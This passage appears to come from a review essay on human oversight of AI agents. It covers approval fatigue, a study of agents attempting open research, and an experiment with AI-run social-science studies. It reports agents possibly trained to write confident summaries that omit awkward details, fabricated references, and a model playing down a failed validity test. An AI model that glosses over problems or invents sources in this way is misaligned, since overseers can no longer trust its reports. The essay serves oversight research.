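Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies design agents makes people worse at supervising them. Someone using an agent has to pursue her own goal while approving the agent's actions. The agent asks for approval so often that she stops reading the requests closely, which software companies call approval fatigue. She also does less of the underlying work herself and gradually loses the skill to judge it, as Bainbridge warned would happen to factory operators.

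The paper then describes a feedback loop that Bainbridge's factories did not have. Developers often train and evaluate agents using people's approval, so if tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training can favour agents that write confident summaries and leave out awkward details. Those summaries make careful review harder, which makes the next round of approvals even less reliable.

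Each step is plausible, but some have stronger evidence than others. The growing number of silent approvals at He and colleagues' company is consistent with approval fatigue, but a doubled workload would explain it without any loss of skill. Most of the evidence on skill comes from other kinds of work and from people's own reports. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and cite no case where anyone has observed all of it.

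Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people may adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, but a search engine only returns pages to read, while an agent takes actions that somebody has to authorise. The second is that better explanations may help, but tired people may not read them, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results support that doubt. The third is that better-trained agents may need less supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown this, and that approval from inattentive people is a poor way to train agents. This reply is weaker when developers can measure a system's errors independently, because they could then reduce supervision based on evidence.

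Their remedies include asking for approval only when an action has serious consequences, grouping related actions so that a person can judge them together, and rotating reviewers. They also suggest having people record their own view before seeing the agent's, although a similar step did not help the physicians in the heart-sound experiment.

The most useful proposal may be to plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the reviewer catches. This gives an estimate of the share of errors she corrects, which helps determine whether review improves on the model alone. If she caught 30 of 50 planted errors in spring and only 15 of 50 in autumn, the drop would probably not be due to chance, and her employer could give her a rest or more practice. But planted errors may be easier to spot than an agent's own, and someone has to make sure they never reach users. Mitchell and colleagues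 also warn that employers could use such records to judge staff.

### Experts judging AI research

Tests help even less when an agent does scientific research, because nobody can write one that checks whether it has answered an open question well. Researchers have submitted AI-written papers to blind peer review, but reviewers are overworked and often disagree. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a different approach. The research team gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' own authors then graded the results.

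The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. Checking only whether the programs ran would not have revealed this. The authors had worked on the same questions, so they were well placed to judge, though they might also have preferred answers that resembled their own. Two papers are too few to estimate a general failure rate. But the study is from July 2026, more recent than METR's, and it suggests that newer agents have improved more at building what a project needs than at deciding what would answer its question.

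Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested whether a few human decisions could make AI-run social science more reliable. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce 200 complete studies from four collections of health and population data. In half the runs, the model worked alone from start to finish. In the other half, fixed code prepared the data and did the calculations, and a person decided which question to study, whether the method could answer it, and whether to publish.

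Three experts, who did not know how each study was produced, found a critical failure in 72% of the runs without these controls and 16% of those with them. Invented references and other fabrications were the main problem in 21 of the runs without controls and three of those with them. The gap was largest for a set of population registers from Qing-dynasty China, which the model had probably seen little about in training.

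When Zhu and colleagues calculated the 16% failure rate, they did not count a run as a failure if the person refused to publish it. In the controlled group, 35% of the 100 runs had a method that could not support their conclusion about cause and effect. At least 19 runs therefore had this fault without counting as failures, presumably because a person stopped them. Stopping a bad study is a real benefit, but a person who refused everything would have a failure rate of zero. The figures show that fewer bad studies got through, but not how many more good ones the controls produced.

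A smaller experiment measured the effects of the human decisions and the fixed code separately. Each cell gives the failure rate in 20 runs.

| | With human decisions | Without human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Adding people to the uncontrolled system cut failures from 70% to 45%, and adding fixed code instead cut them to 35%. The two results differ by only two runs, so the experiment can't show which control helped more. But it suggests that some of the improvement in the main experiment didn't come from human judgement. A stronger model might write better code and invent fewer references, which would leave less for either control to fix.

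One run shows how automated checks and human review can work together. The model proposed measuring whether a Chinese rural health insurance scheme had reduced inflammation by comparing rural and urban people before and after the scheme began. This comparison is valid only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without the scheme. The fixed code tested this and found that their trends were already diverging before the scheme started. In early drafts, the model played down the problem and tried to work around it. The person in charge refused to publish the study because of the test result, which the model could not leave out.
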